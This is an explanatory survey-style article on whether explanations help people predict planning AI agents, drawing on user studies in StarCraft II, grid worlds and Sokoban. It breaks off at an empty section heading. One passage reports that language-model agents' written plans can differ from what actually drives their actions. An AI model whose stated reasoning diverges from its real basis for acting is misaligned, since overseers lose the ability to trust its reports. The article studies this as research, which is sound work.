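# Whether explanation methods let people predict what planning AI systems will do

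## What it means to predict a planning system from an explanation

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence look for ways to describe, in terms a person can follow, why an AI system does what it does. Much of the early work dealt with classifiers, programs that take one input, such as a film review or a loan application, and return one label. Other AI systems act over many steps, and some choose each action by looking ahead. These include game-playing programs, robots with route planners, and many agents built on language models, which carry out long tasks by searching the web, running code or using other software. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents that learn by trial and error.

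One test of an explanation is whether people who have seen it predict the system's behaviour better than people who have not. Prediction is useful in practice because someone who foresees a harmful action can intervene. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light to save time. Researchers disagree about how often explanations improve people's predictions, partly because they measure different things under the same name.

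### A robot, a dock and a wet floor

In a simple example, a robot moves on a floor of twelve squares, in two rows of six. It starts on the second square of the bottom row, and its charging dock is on the sixth square of that row. The third square of the bottom row is wet. A wall between the rows has gaps only at the far left and the far right. Each turn, the robot moves one square left, right, up or down.

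The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, which here means where the robot stands and which squares are wet. An *action* is one move. A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that an agent uses to pick an action in each state. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each action. In this example, the robot loses 1 point for every move and gains 20 for reaching the dock. If it enters the wet square, it has a one-in-four chance of falling, which loses it 24 points but does not end the game.

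An agent trained by reinforcement learning, the usual name for learning from rewards by trial and error, adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over the whole game. Because falls are a matter of chance, the quantity to compare is *expected future reward*, the average total over many repetitions. The straight route takes four moves and carries an average fall cost of 6, so it is worth 20 − 4 − 6 = 10 points. The way round goes one square left, up through the gap, five squares right and down to the dock. That makes eight moves with no risk, worth 20 − 8 = 12. The best first move is therefore left, away from the dock. (Many real systems also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. The example leaves this out.)

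### How an agent can arrive at the same move

*Planning* means choosing an action by working out what would follow from several possible actions. A robot may turn left with or without planning, and the difference matters to anyone trying to explain the turn.

An *explicit planner* has a separate *world model*, a learned or written model that predicts how the environment changes after an action, and a search procedure that runs the model forward. Each imagined sequence of states and actions is a *rollout*. MuZero, a game-playing system, uses Monte Carlo Tree Search, which generates many rollouts, concentrates them on promising moves, and plays the move it has tried most often. Thinker, another system that Chung and colleagues studied, learns how to use its world model. A person can read the rollouts of either system but cannot be sure from them what the agent will do later, since MuZero searches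 again at every step and may drop the sequence it favored at the previous one.

An *implicit planner* behaves as if it looks ahead, although it has no built-in search. The standard example is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that runs several rounds of internal computation before each move. *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez et al., 2019) tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network solved considerably more levels when it had extra time before its first move, as one would expect of a planner.

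Behavior of this kind could also come from many learned rules of thumb. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) therefore sets a stricter standard, requiring that the agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. It finds internal evidence that a DRC agent meets this standard. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several candidate plans and selects the one with the highest predicted value. It finds strong evidence of plans in the network and very little evidence of search.

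A robot that does not plan may have learned to turn left on the second square after falling often enough. From outside, it looks the same as a planner until somebody dries the floor. A planner with an up-to-date world model then goes straight to the dock, while the other robot may still turn left out of habit and take the long way round. The explanation "It turns left to avoid the wet square" would help people predict what the planner does but would mislead them about the other robot.

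Agents built on language models do not fit neatly into these types. Many write out a plan in words before they act, but Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, warn that this text can differ from what drives the behavior, especially when tool results or stored memory dominate later decisions. They also argue that explaining an agent requires explaining a whole trajectory of states, actions and observations, rather than one output as with a classifier, and that an early error in the trajectory may cause harm many steps later.

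### Why looking ahead helps and hinders prediction

An observer who knows a system's goal can predict much of what it will do without knowing how it works. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) illustrates this with a chess computer. The best programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the code, so an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the computer to make it. The same method works for the robot on the wet floor. Anyone who knows the points and the odds of a fall can do the calculation above and predict "left" without having watched the robot.

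Dennett noted that such predictions can fail when the observer doesn't know the computer's goals or information, when those goals don't single out one best move, or when the observer is worse than the computer at finding that move. An explanation can plausibly supply the missing goals and information. For example, people who are told that a fall loses 24 points can do the arithmetic. It is much less clear how an explanation could make up for a difference in skill.

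*Vingean uncertainty* is an observer's uncertainty about the actions of a system that plans better than the observer does. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers played worse than it did, so they could not foresee all its moves, but they could still expect it to steer toward a win. The LessWrong essay named after the concept compares Deep Blue with an imaginary "RandomBlue", which picks each move at random according to an observer's probabilities for Deep Blue's move. The observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but the forecast for the end of the game is very different. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something good, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably bad. *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example, in which a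 passenger cannot predict a friend's turns on the drive to the airport but can confidently predict the arrival.

If the argument is right, it limits how well explanations can help people predict an agent's next move in domains where the agent is much stronger than they are. An explanation that shows the chosen line of play would avoid this limit, but the person would then be reading the answer instead of predicting it. The essay makes an exception for domains so simple that people already know the best play, such as the wet floor.

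Real agents take many steps that look wrong. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Move 37 in the 2016 Go match between its program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sae Dol. Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. The Sokoban network studied by Taufeeque and colleagues sometimes paces in circles before an irreversible push. The pacing makes no progress on the board, but it gives the network more rounds of computation to improve its plan. An observer who reasoned only from the goal of the puzzle would not expect the pacing.

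### What there is to predict

"Predicting the agent" can mean at least five things, and a person may be good at one and hopeless at another.

| Target | In the wet-floor game | As a test |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Left | Easy to check, sometimes easy to guess, and not very informative in a task of a thousand steps |
| Sequence of actions | Left, up, right, right, right | One error spoils the whole answer |
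| Event within some number of steps | Whether the robot enters the wet square in the next five moves (it does not) | Close to what a supervisor needs to know, and answerable without the exact route |
| Goal | Reach the dock, as opposed to, say, visiting every square | Requires agents with known, different goals, so that there is a right answer |
| Final outcome | The robot is on the dock after eight moves | Leaves out everything that happens on the way |

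Gyevnar and Towers (2025) compare several of these targets in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. To test goal prediction, they propose training separate agents on different reward functions and asking people to pick each agent's goal from a list. They would also like to test predictions of sub-goals, which cover the next few actions, but acknowledge that there is no objective way to establish an agent's "true" sub-goal. Which explanations perform well can depend on the target. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), the explanations that dealt mainly with an agent's next action were the worst at helping people identify its goal.

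Chung and colleagues define two of the targets formally. Action prediction means estimating the probability of each possible sequence of the next L actions, given the current state and action. Event prediction means estimating the probability that a specified event happens at least once in the next L steps. In Sokoban, they set L to 5 and defined the event as the agent standing on a randomly chosen square. They counted an action prediction as correct only if all five actions were right. Their predictors were trained networks, not people.

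Requiring every step to be correct lowers scores sharply. If a person predicts each step correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, they will predict five steps in a row correctly about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 95% accuracy per step, that figure rises to 77%. Two studies of the same explanation could therefore report a gain of 5 percentage points or 18, depending on whether they score single steps or whole sequences.

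Independence is also a strong assumption, because errors in predicting a route tend to cluster. With 90% accuracy per step, the share of perfect five-step forecasts can be anywhere from 50%, if no forecast contains more than one mistake, to 90%, if every forecast with a mistake is wrong at all five steps. Accuracy on single steps can also overstate how well someone has predicted the route. If someone expects the robot to go straight to the dock, they might predict "right" four times. If the robot actually goes left, up, right, right, they score two out of four despite having the wrong route in mind.

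### Explanations and the tests for them

A *local explanation* covers one decision in one state. For the robot's first move, it might be "going right loses 4 points for moves and an expected 6 for falls, while going left loses 8 for moves". A *global explanation* covers the whole policy, such as "the robot goes round a wet square whenever the detour adds fewer than six moves". *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests that local explanations suit justifying a particular decision, while global ones suit scientific understanding or detecting bias. A local explanation leaves more of the work of prediction to the reader, who must judge how far its reasons apply in other states.

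Doshi-Velez and Kim also named the two tests that most later studies use. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an explanation and an input and must predict what the system will do, whether or not it is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, as they first described it, the person sees an input, an output and an explanation, and must say how to change the input to get a different output.

Both tests have since changed. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) noticed that forward simulation becomes trivial if the explanation gives the answer away, so they explained one set of examples and tested people on another. They also reversed the counterfactual test so that people see one decision explained and then predict the decision on an edited input, which is what the term now usually means. In the wet-floor example, people might be asked what the robot would do if a fall cost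 only 12 points. The straight route would then be worth 20 − 4 − 3 = 13 against 12 for the detour, so the robot should go right. A person can work this out by understanding the trade-off, but not by memorizing "it avoids water", which gives the wrong answer.

Explanations that give away the answer are a particular problem when testing whether people can predict planners. The most natural explanation of an explicit planner is its own plan, which contains the next action. Gyevnar and Towers consider it a drawback of next-action tests that they exclude such explanations, which may be exactly what a user needs. When people do see the plan, they still have to predict whether the agent will follow it.

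### The need for a control group

People predict many actions correctly without an explanation. On its first move the robot can only go left or right, so a random guess is right half the time. Once it has gone left, the remaining seven moves are obvious. Someone who gets only the first move wrong therefore scores 87.5%, and even a perfect explanation can add no more than 12.5 points. Researchers who reported only that people with the explanation reached 100% would greatly overstate its effect, but averaging over all eight moves could lead them to dismiss an explanation that let people predict the only real decision in the game.

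People can often predict a real classifier's decisions without an explanation. Hase and Bansal's participants, who predicted two-way decisions, were right about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on income records before they saw any explanation. Language models standing in for human participants can also do this. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave such models only a description of a classification task and the names of the classes, with no examples of the classifier's behavior. On several datasets, the models' predictions matched the classifier's more than 70% of the time. The researchers chose test items half of which the classifier got wrong, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. To reach 70%, the language models must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

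The relevant measure is therefore *prediction gain*, the accuracy with an explanation minus the accuracy without it, under otherwise equal conditions. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the gain is 10 points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also divides the gain by the gap between the starting accuracy and 100%. In this example the gap is 40 points, so the explanation closes a quarter of it. A rise from 90% to 95% is only 5 points but closes half the gap. This normalized figure makes studies with different starting points easier to compare, but it becomes unstable when the starting accuracy is close to 100%, because the divisor is tiny. Either figure can be negative if an explanation misleads people.

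Sample size also matters. With 100 independent answers in each group, a rise from 60% to 70% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +23 points, which is compatible with no effect. With 1,000 answers in each group, the interval narrows to about +6 to +14 points.

Comparing predictions made with and without an explanation under otherwise equal conditions takes some work. Many studies question the same people twice. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's run, predicted its next action, received an explanation, and predicted the action again. This controls for differences in ability between people, but the second prediction also benefits from a second look. Comparing several kinds of explanation with one another, as that study did, removes part of this effect, and adding a separate control group that answers twice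 with no explanation removes more. When the predictor is a language model, researchers can run the two conditions separately. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) supplies the original question, the answer and the changed question in both phases, and adds the explanation only in the second.

Hase and Bansal add two precautions. People must answer every item, so that an explanation cannot score well by covering only a few easy cases. The test must also include as many of the system's errors as successes, because otherwise people can do well by solving the task themselves. A test for a planning agent would likewise include blunders and odd-looking moves along with sensible ones.

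### Satisfaction, trust and faithfulness are different measurements

Studies of explanations often report other results alongside prediction, or instead of it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) separates such results, with a different hypothesis for whether explanations help non-experts recognize the causes of an agent's failures, increase their satisfaction, increase their trust, and reduce their mental effort. An explanation could have any one of these effects without the others.

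Satisfaction is a person's own report that an explanation is clear or helpful. Gyevnar and Towers accept such ratings as a record of preferences but object to using them as proof that an explanation works. Trust is a willingness to rely on the system, and more trust is good only if the system is reliable. If a badly trained robot always walks straight through the wet square, an explanation that showed this would improve people's predictions and should lower their trust.

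An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the behavior. Researchers disagree about how faithfulness relates to prediction. Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the system does on related inputs, so prediction gain can measure faithfulness. Poché and colleagues treat faithfulness as an internal property of the explanation, which does not show whether anyone can use it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions the view that predictability by people is a special case of faithfulness, but uses the prediction test to measure usefulness.

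It seems safer to treat faithfulness and usefulness for prediction as separate properties, because an explanation can have either without the other. A printout of all 1.29 million parameters of the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied would be perfectly faithful, but it would not help anyone predict the network's next push. "The robot likes the left wall" is a false account of a planning robot, yet it correctly predicts the first move as long as the square stays wet. Counterfactual tests are better at exposing this kind of explanation, provided that they change the real cause of the behavior. In this case, drying the floor would expose the false explanation, but moving the dock one square would not.

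Researchers who accept most of these distinctions still hold four different views on what explanations are good for. Some think that explaining an agent's reasons, such as the points at stake in each move, lets people predict what it will do in situations they have never seen. Sceptics reply that explanations mainly make people feel they understand the agent, while their predictions stay about as good as before. A third group would leave the predicting to trained predictors and simulations of the agent. A fourth would rather change the planner so that it behaves as people already expect.

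## The view that explaining an agent's reasons lets people predict it

When an agent acts toward a goal, a few causes often determine what it does in many situations. In the wet-floor game, suppose that each of the eleven squares other than the dock can be wet or dry. That makes 2,048 possible floors, and since the robot can stand on any of the eleven squares, a complete list of its moves would have 22,528 entries. No one could learn that list, but a person who knows the map, the points and the odds of a fall can work out any entry, including entries for floors that the robot has never crossed. Watching recorded runs would give the same person only the entries that came up in those runs.

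If this argument is right, explanations of an agent's reasons should help people predict what it will do next, even in situations that differ from the ones explained. They should also help people recognize the agent's goals.

Supporters of the view also appeal to psychology. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) draws on research suggesting that people understand events through cause and effect, and by comparing what happened with what might have happened. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), studied how people explain the behaviour of AI agents. Thirty people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations. They most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, and next most often things the agent would do later. One participant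 wrote that the agent wanted barracks so that it could train soldiers and attack. If people already think about agents this way, explanations that take the same form should be easy to use.

### How an action influence model answers "why" and "why not"

Madumal and colleagues explain *model-free* agents, which learn a policy without learning how their environment works. Such an agent stores no reasons to report, so they build a causal account alongside it, called an action influence model. Their main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training marines and attacking. Nine variables describe the state, including the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and allied units.

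A person starts by drawing a graph. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Each arrow is labeled with an action, because the effect occurs only when the agent takes that action. For example, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the number of allied units only when the agent trains marines. The variables with no arrows leading out of them stand for the rewards, which here are the numbers of enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed.

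The graph shows the direction of each effect but not its size. To estimate the sizes, a program saves every step of the agent's training and fits equations to the saved steps. For instance, it uses the steps on which the agent built a depot to update only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. Simple linear regression is usually good enough.

To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. More depots allow more allied units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. Because a long chain could overwhelm the reader, the program keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the last step before the reward, and the reward itself. The depot chain is so short that the program leaves nothing out.

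Answering a "why not" question takes two chains, one for the action the agent took and one for the alternative. Suppose the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 allied units, and someone asks why it built a depot instead of barracks. The program finds the chain for barracks, which also runs through allied units to the destroyed units and buildings. It then uses the equations to estimate a state in which barracks would have been the right choice. That state has three depots but is otherwise the same. The program discards everything the two cases share, leaving only the difference between one depot and three. The resulting explanation is that the agent built a depot to get more depots, in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings. It omits the number three, so the reader can't tell from it when the agent will switch to barracks.

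Before involving people, Madumal and colleagues checked how well a program could predict the agent's actions from the equations. The program was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but the best results in five other simple environments ranged from 57% to 86%. The human study used StarCraft II, the game in which the causal model fitted best.

### The StarCraft II study

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly into four groups. One group watched video of the agent without explanations. Another received an older kind of explanation, which named a variable that the action was likely to increase. The other two received causal explanations, one group in abstract form and the other in more detail. People who received explanations watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why" or "why not" about any action as often as they liked. Each answer included a sentence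 and a diagram.

Everyone then watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. In four of them, the behavior followed a causal chain that had come up before, with different numbers. In the other four, the behavior was new, but people could work it out by combining chains they had seen.

A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16. The average score was 10.90 with the abstract causal explanations, 10.20 with the detailed ones, 8.97 with the older explanations and 8.53 with video alone. The abstract causal explanations did significantly better than video alone (p = 0.006) and the older explanations (p = 0.034), but the detailed ones did not.

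The scoring is flawed because someone who answered "I don't know" eight times would get 8 points, almost as many as the average person in the video group. Madumal and colleagues therefore rescored the answers, giving no points for "I don't know". The averages hardly changed (10.90, 10.10, 8.93 and 8.47), and the advantage of the abstract causal explanations remained significant. The small changes imply that people chose "I don't know" only about six times in 960 answers.

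Converted to accuracy, the rescored averages mean that people given abstract causal explanations predicted correctly 68% of the time, compared with 53% for people given video alone. The difference is 15 points, or a little more than one extra correct answer out of eight. The paper's confidence interval for this difference, converted the same way, runs from about 3 to 27 points.

People given causal explanations predicted the agent better, but they did not rate their understanding of it significantly higher. Trust did not change significantly either. The researchers suggested that people might need more interaction with the agent to build trust, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player.

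The group with the older explanations also had text and a diagram to study, so extra reading is unlikely to account for the whole gain. The evidence is weaker for new situations, where explanations of reasons should help most. Participants did slightly worse on the four clips with new behavior, and the paper's significance tests compare the groups only on all eight clips together.

The participants may also have learned about the game rather than the agent. The graph describes how the game works, and people who learned the same facts from a strategy guide might predict a sensible player just as well. Scores did not correlate significantly with experience of StarCraft II, which is some evidence against this, but the study's version of the game differed from the usual one. A better check would be to give one group the graph as a lesson about the game, without mentioning the agent.

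### A second test with three scenarios

A related weakness, acknowledged in the follow-up study, is that the equations describe the environment and not the agent's policy. The explanations therefore show why an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it. The difference matters when an agent has a flawed policy, as with the robot that still turns left when the floor is dry.

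To fix this, the researchers trained a small decision tree to imitate the agent. A simpler model that imitates an agent is called a *surrogate*. The path through the tree to an action gives the conditions under which the agent takes it, and the program keeps only the conditions that also lie on the causal chain. A separate network predicts a later action that the current one makes possible. The researchers call the result a *distal* explanation. When the agent trains marines, for example, the distal explanation adds two facts to the original causal explanation: the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and more marines will enable it to attack.

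Ninety people tried three scenarios built in StarCraft II. Each person saw every scenario and every type of explanation, in varying combinations, and answered four questions per scenario. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
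| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The original causal explanations again produced a gain of 15 points in the first scenario, but gains of only 9 and 4 points in the others. Only the 15-point gain was significant (p = 0.019), and that test treated all 120 answers in each condition as independent, even though each person gave four of them. A test that did not assume independence gave p = 0.056, so the follow-up only weakly supports the original finding.

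The distal explanations did better, with significant gains of 22 and 18 points over no explanation in the first two scenarios. But they were not significantly better than the causal explanations in those scenarios, so crediting the extra information would be premature. Their largest gain came in the third scenario, where the researchers asked people what they would do next to help the agent, so that result concerns cooperation more than prediction.

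### Explanations that supply a missing fact

Gains can be larger when the explanation supplies one important fact that people lack. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that a trained agent often keeps just one number for each action, its expected future reward. People cannot tell from that number where the reward comes from. The researchers therefore train extra networks, called *influence predictors*, alongside the agent, one for each source of reward, such as a goal or a staircase that the agent might fall down.

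An influence predictor learns from the agent's own experience but counts only rewards from its own source. For source c, it estimates

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′),

where r_c is the reward that source c gives when the agent takes action a in state s, γ is the discount on later rewards, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Taking the absolute value of r_c turns penalties into positive numbers, so U_c measures how strongly the source affects a situation, for good or ill. When someone asks why the agent did not take another route, the program simulates both routes and compares the average influence of each source along them. The answer might be that the other route passes close to dangerous blue obstacles.

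In the first experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square. Some colored shapes on the grid were dangerous, but participants did not know which. After each person's first guess, the researchers chose which shapes were dangerous so that the guess was wrong. Participants then saw the correct route, most of them with some kind of explanation, and made two more predictions on new grids.

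Of the people given experiential explanations, 86% (18 of 21) got both predictions right, compared with 55% (11 of 20) of those who saw only the correct route. The difference is statistically significant, but the groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 57 percentage points. Both predictions were also right for 63% of those who saw a map of the agent's expected rewards and 67% of those who saw the average expected reward of each route. Neither result is significantly worse than the experiential group's.

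This experiment fits the view well, because one fact about the agent's reasons carried over to new grids. About 71% of the people given experiential explanations used the same kind of information to justify their predictions. However, the task had only two possible answers and one hidden fact. The sentence "the agent avoids blue squares" might have worked just as well without any influence predictors.

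In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, the fact people lack is the agent's strategy. A medic and an engineer move through 20 rooms after a disaster. They may explore every room first, deal with rubble and victims as they find them, or follow a fixed route and ignore the rubble and victims. The researchers train a decision tree to imitate the agent, extract the conditions that lead to its current action, and have a language model turn them into an explanation. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method that also let people ask follow-up questions.

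The decision tree adds information about the agent. Without it, the language model tended to predict that the agents would help victims as soon as possible. The researchers tested the model on ambiguous situations, where the first two strategies would lead to the same move. When the agents were exploring first, the model identified their strategy in none of 20 cases without the tree and in 18 of 20 with it.

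The 29 university students in the human study predicted significantly better after reading an explanation than before. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix match the results to different comparisons. The odds of a correct answer rose either about 4-fold or about 14-fold, so someone who started with a 50% chance of answering correctly would reach about 80% or 93%.

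The researchers also found no significant difference between these explanations and ones written by a human expert. This is only weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the comparison depended on 16 pairs of answers in which one kind of explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, and even a split of 12 to 4 would not have been significant.

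Some features of the study probably favored the explanations. Participants were instructed to predict the next move based on the explanation, and the explanations often named the room the agent was heading for, which can determine the next step. The method also produces an explanation only when the decision tree chooses the same action as the agent. This excludes the cases where the tree is most likely to mislead people, and it conflicts with Hase and Bansal's rule that people should have to answer every item.

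Participants were poor at spotting false statements in the explanations. Whether they marked an explanation as containing errors was not significantly related to whether it did. Yet false statements did not make their predictions significantly worse. A wrong detail may do little harm if the explanation gets the agent's strategy right, but participants' failure to spot errors suggests that people would not notice if the strategy were wrong. In interviews, some participants defended explanations that did not match the agent's strategy, saying the explanations could be true of some other agent.

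### Predicting moves without learning preferences

Another way to convey an agent's reasons is to show a *counterfactual state*, a situation in which the agent would have taken another action. Earlier methods usually look for the smallest visible change that would alter the action. In a game, however, a small visible change may take many moves to make. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, instead search through sequences of moves from the current state. They prefer sequences that are short, that the agent would probably choose itself, and that reliably end in a state where it takes the other action.

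A user study compared RACCER with an older method, GANterfactual-RL, in a five-by-five grid world where the agent tries to shoot a dragon, with trees and walls in the way. The study included 121 participants who passed attention checks. For each of two agents, they studied ten situations with counterfactual states and then predicted the agent's action in ten others without explanations. Participants who had seen RACCER's states were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for those who had seen GANterfactual-RL's (p = 0.0185).

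Every group received explanations, so the study cannot show whether either method helped. In Gajcin and Dusparic's tests in the same grid world, only 58% of the older method's counterfactual states led the agent to take the stated action, compared with all of RACCER's, so part of the 5-point difference may come from misleading explanations in the group that used the older method.

The study also tested whether people had learned the agents' preferences. One agent avoided costly actions and walked around walls, while the other chopped through them to finish sooner. Participants had to say which agent they would choose to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. Those who had seen RACCER's states chose correctly 53% of the time and the others 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant.

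People could therefore predict about three-quarters of the agents' actions while hardly knowing which agent took cost into account. This is some evidence against the idea that explanations improve prediction by teaching people an agent's reasons. A defender could reply that counterfactual states show only *when* an agent changes its action and leave people to infer why. If so, the study is a reason to state the costs and goals directly.

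### Where the causes come from

Both StarCraft II studies relied on causal graphs drawn by hand. The follow-up acknowledges that this may become infeasible in larger domains. Using hand-drawn graphs also makes it unclear how much of the benefit comes from the method and how much from the expert's existing knowledge of the game.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) use the order of events, rather than a graph, to explain teams whose members each follow their own policy and see only part of the environment. Their program records the order in which agents complete tasks over many simulated runs, then works out what must or may happen before a given task. An explanation might be that agents 2 and 4 can do task C only after someone has done task A, and perhaps task B as well. In their user studies, these explanations and accompanying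 summaries significantly improved people's answers to questions about the agents. Relying on the order of events can make a team's habit look like a requirement, but this affects prediction only if the habit changes.

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) come closer to learning the graph itself. In MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game, experts choose the variables, such as the number of barracks or of each type of soldier. A program then estimates from recorded games how much an increase in one variable changes another when the rest stay the same. It draws an arrow between the two if at least 97.5% of its estimates have the same sign. The graph for a particular moment in a game might show that more barracks lead to more of the agent's long-range soldiers, which reduce the number of the enemy's heavy soldiers.

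Eight people with long experience of strategy games answered questions about what would happen next. They got 8 out of 8 right with the causal graph and 4 out of 8 without it, and each person answered different questions in the two conditions. If each person gave one answer per condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse, which gives a p-value of 0.125. The researchers describe the study as exploratory.

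The two conditions differed in more than the explanation. Without the graph, participants could look back at earlier moments in the game and see scores for how much each feature mattered, but with the graph they could not look back. The comparison therefore cannot show how much the graph alone contributed, and the missing history may have worsened results in the graph condition.

The questions suited the graph. One was how the agent would respond when the enemy started to build heavy soldiers, and the graph's chain from barracks to long-range soldiers to fewer enemy heavies nearly shows the answer. Another was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavies. People could read that answer off the arrows, and the question was more about the course of the game than about the agent's choices.

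All of these experiments used small games in which a few variables explain much of what happens. One would expect explanations of reasons to work best in such games. Zhang and colleagues note that finding and displaying causes among hundreds of variables remains difficult. Even if a graph of that size showed all the right causes, a person might still be unable to work out the next move from it.

The experiments also provide little evidence about agents that plan explicitly. The StarCraft II and MicroRTS agents were model-free, so the researchers had to build a causal account from outside. An explicit planner already has a world model, and a program could in principle extract from it causes and effects that the agent actually uses. This would remove the need for a hand-drawn graph, but people would still have to apply those causes and effects to new situations.

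## The view that explanations create a sense of understanding without better prediction

A person can describe an agent correctly and still fail to predict what it will do. Suppose someone learns from an explanation that the wet-floor robot weighs the length of a detour against the risk of a fall. They could accurately repeat this to somebody else, but on a new floor they wouldn't know whether the robot will go left or right, because that depends on how many moves the detour adds, how likely a fall is and how many points a fall loses.

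Sceptics think that most explanations make people feel they understand an agent without helping them predict what it will do. Many of an agent's decisions are obvious to anyone who knows its goal, so an explanation doesn't help them predict those. In the others, several considerations conflict, and predicting the choice requires knowing how much each one matters and combining them correctly. An explanation of a past decision shows how much each consideration mattered only in that decision. Reading it also takes attention that the person could have spent on the current situation.

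If this view is right, people's descriptions of an agent should improve after an explanation while their predictions stay about the same, and extra information should sometimes make predictions worse. People's ratings of an explanation should also be a poor guide to whether it helps them predict.

The main evidence comes from an experiment in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), which tested two kinds of explanation, saliency maps and reward decomposition.

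### How a saliency map is computed

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of the input that most affected a decision. One way to make it, called perturbation, is to change one part of the input, run the agent again and record how much its output changes. In the wet-floor game, going right is worth 10 points. Drying the wet square would raise this to 16, so that square would appear bright on the map. Wetting a square in the top row would leave the value of going right at 10, so that square would stay dark.

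Anderson and colleagues applied the method to an agent that fights forts and tanks. Their program changed one object at a time. It turned a friend into an enemy, a large object into a small one or a city into a fort, removed a tank, or moved an object's health up and down by 30%. The brightness of object u was

Δ_u = |Q(s′_u, a) − Q(s, a)|,

where Q(s, a) is the future score the agent expects from action a in state s, and s′_u is the same state with object u changed. Each kind of change produced its own map, with colors running from black for no effect through red and yellow to white.

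Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect. A bright spot on the health map shows that an enemy's health matters to the agent, but not whether the agent prefers healthy enemies or weak ones.

### How reward decomposition works

Reward decomposition splits an agent's expected future score into named parts, such as damage done and damage suffered. If c stands for a type of reward, then

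Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a),

and the agent takes the action with the highest total. People see the parts as a row of bars for each action. Here is an invented example in which a tank can attack either of two forts.

| Expected future points | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemy forts | +70 | +40 |
| Destruction of enemy forts | +80 | +100 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −30 | −45 |
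| Total | +120 | +95 |

The totals show only that the large fort scores 25 points higher. The parts show a person why. The agent's predictions for the large fort include more damage and less harm to its friends, which together outweigh a smaller gain from destroying forts. A person can also use the parts to guess when the choice would change. If damage to enemy forts earned no points, the totals would be 50 and 55, and the agent would choose the small fort. This guess is rough because each part is a forecast for the agent's current policy, and an agent trained on different rewards would play differently.

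The agent learns each part from experience. After every move, the training program updates

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α (R_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)).

R_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action it takes there, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The parts add up to the agent's total, unlike the influence predictors of Alabdulkarim and colleagues. Reward bars are therefore unusually faithful because they show the numbers that the agent compares when it chooses, so if they fail to help people predict, unfaithfulness is not the reason.

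### An experiment with 124 people and 14 decisions

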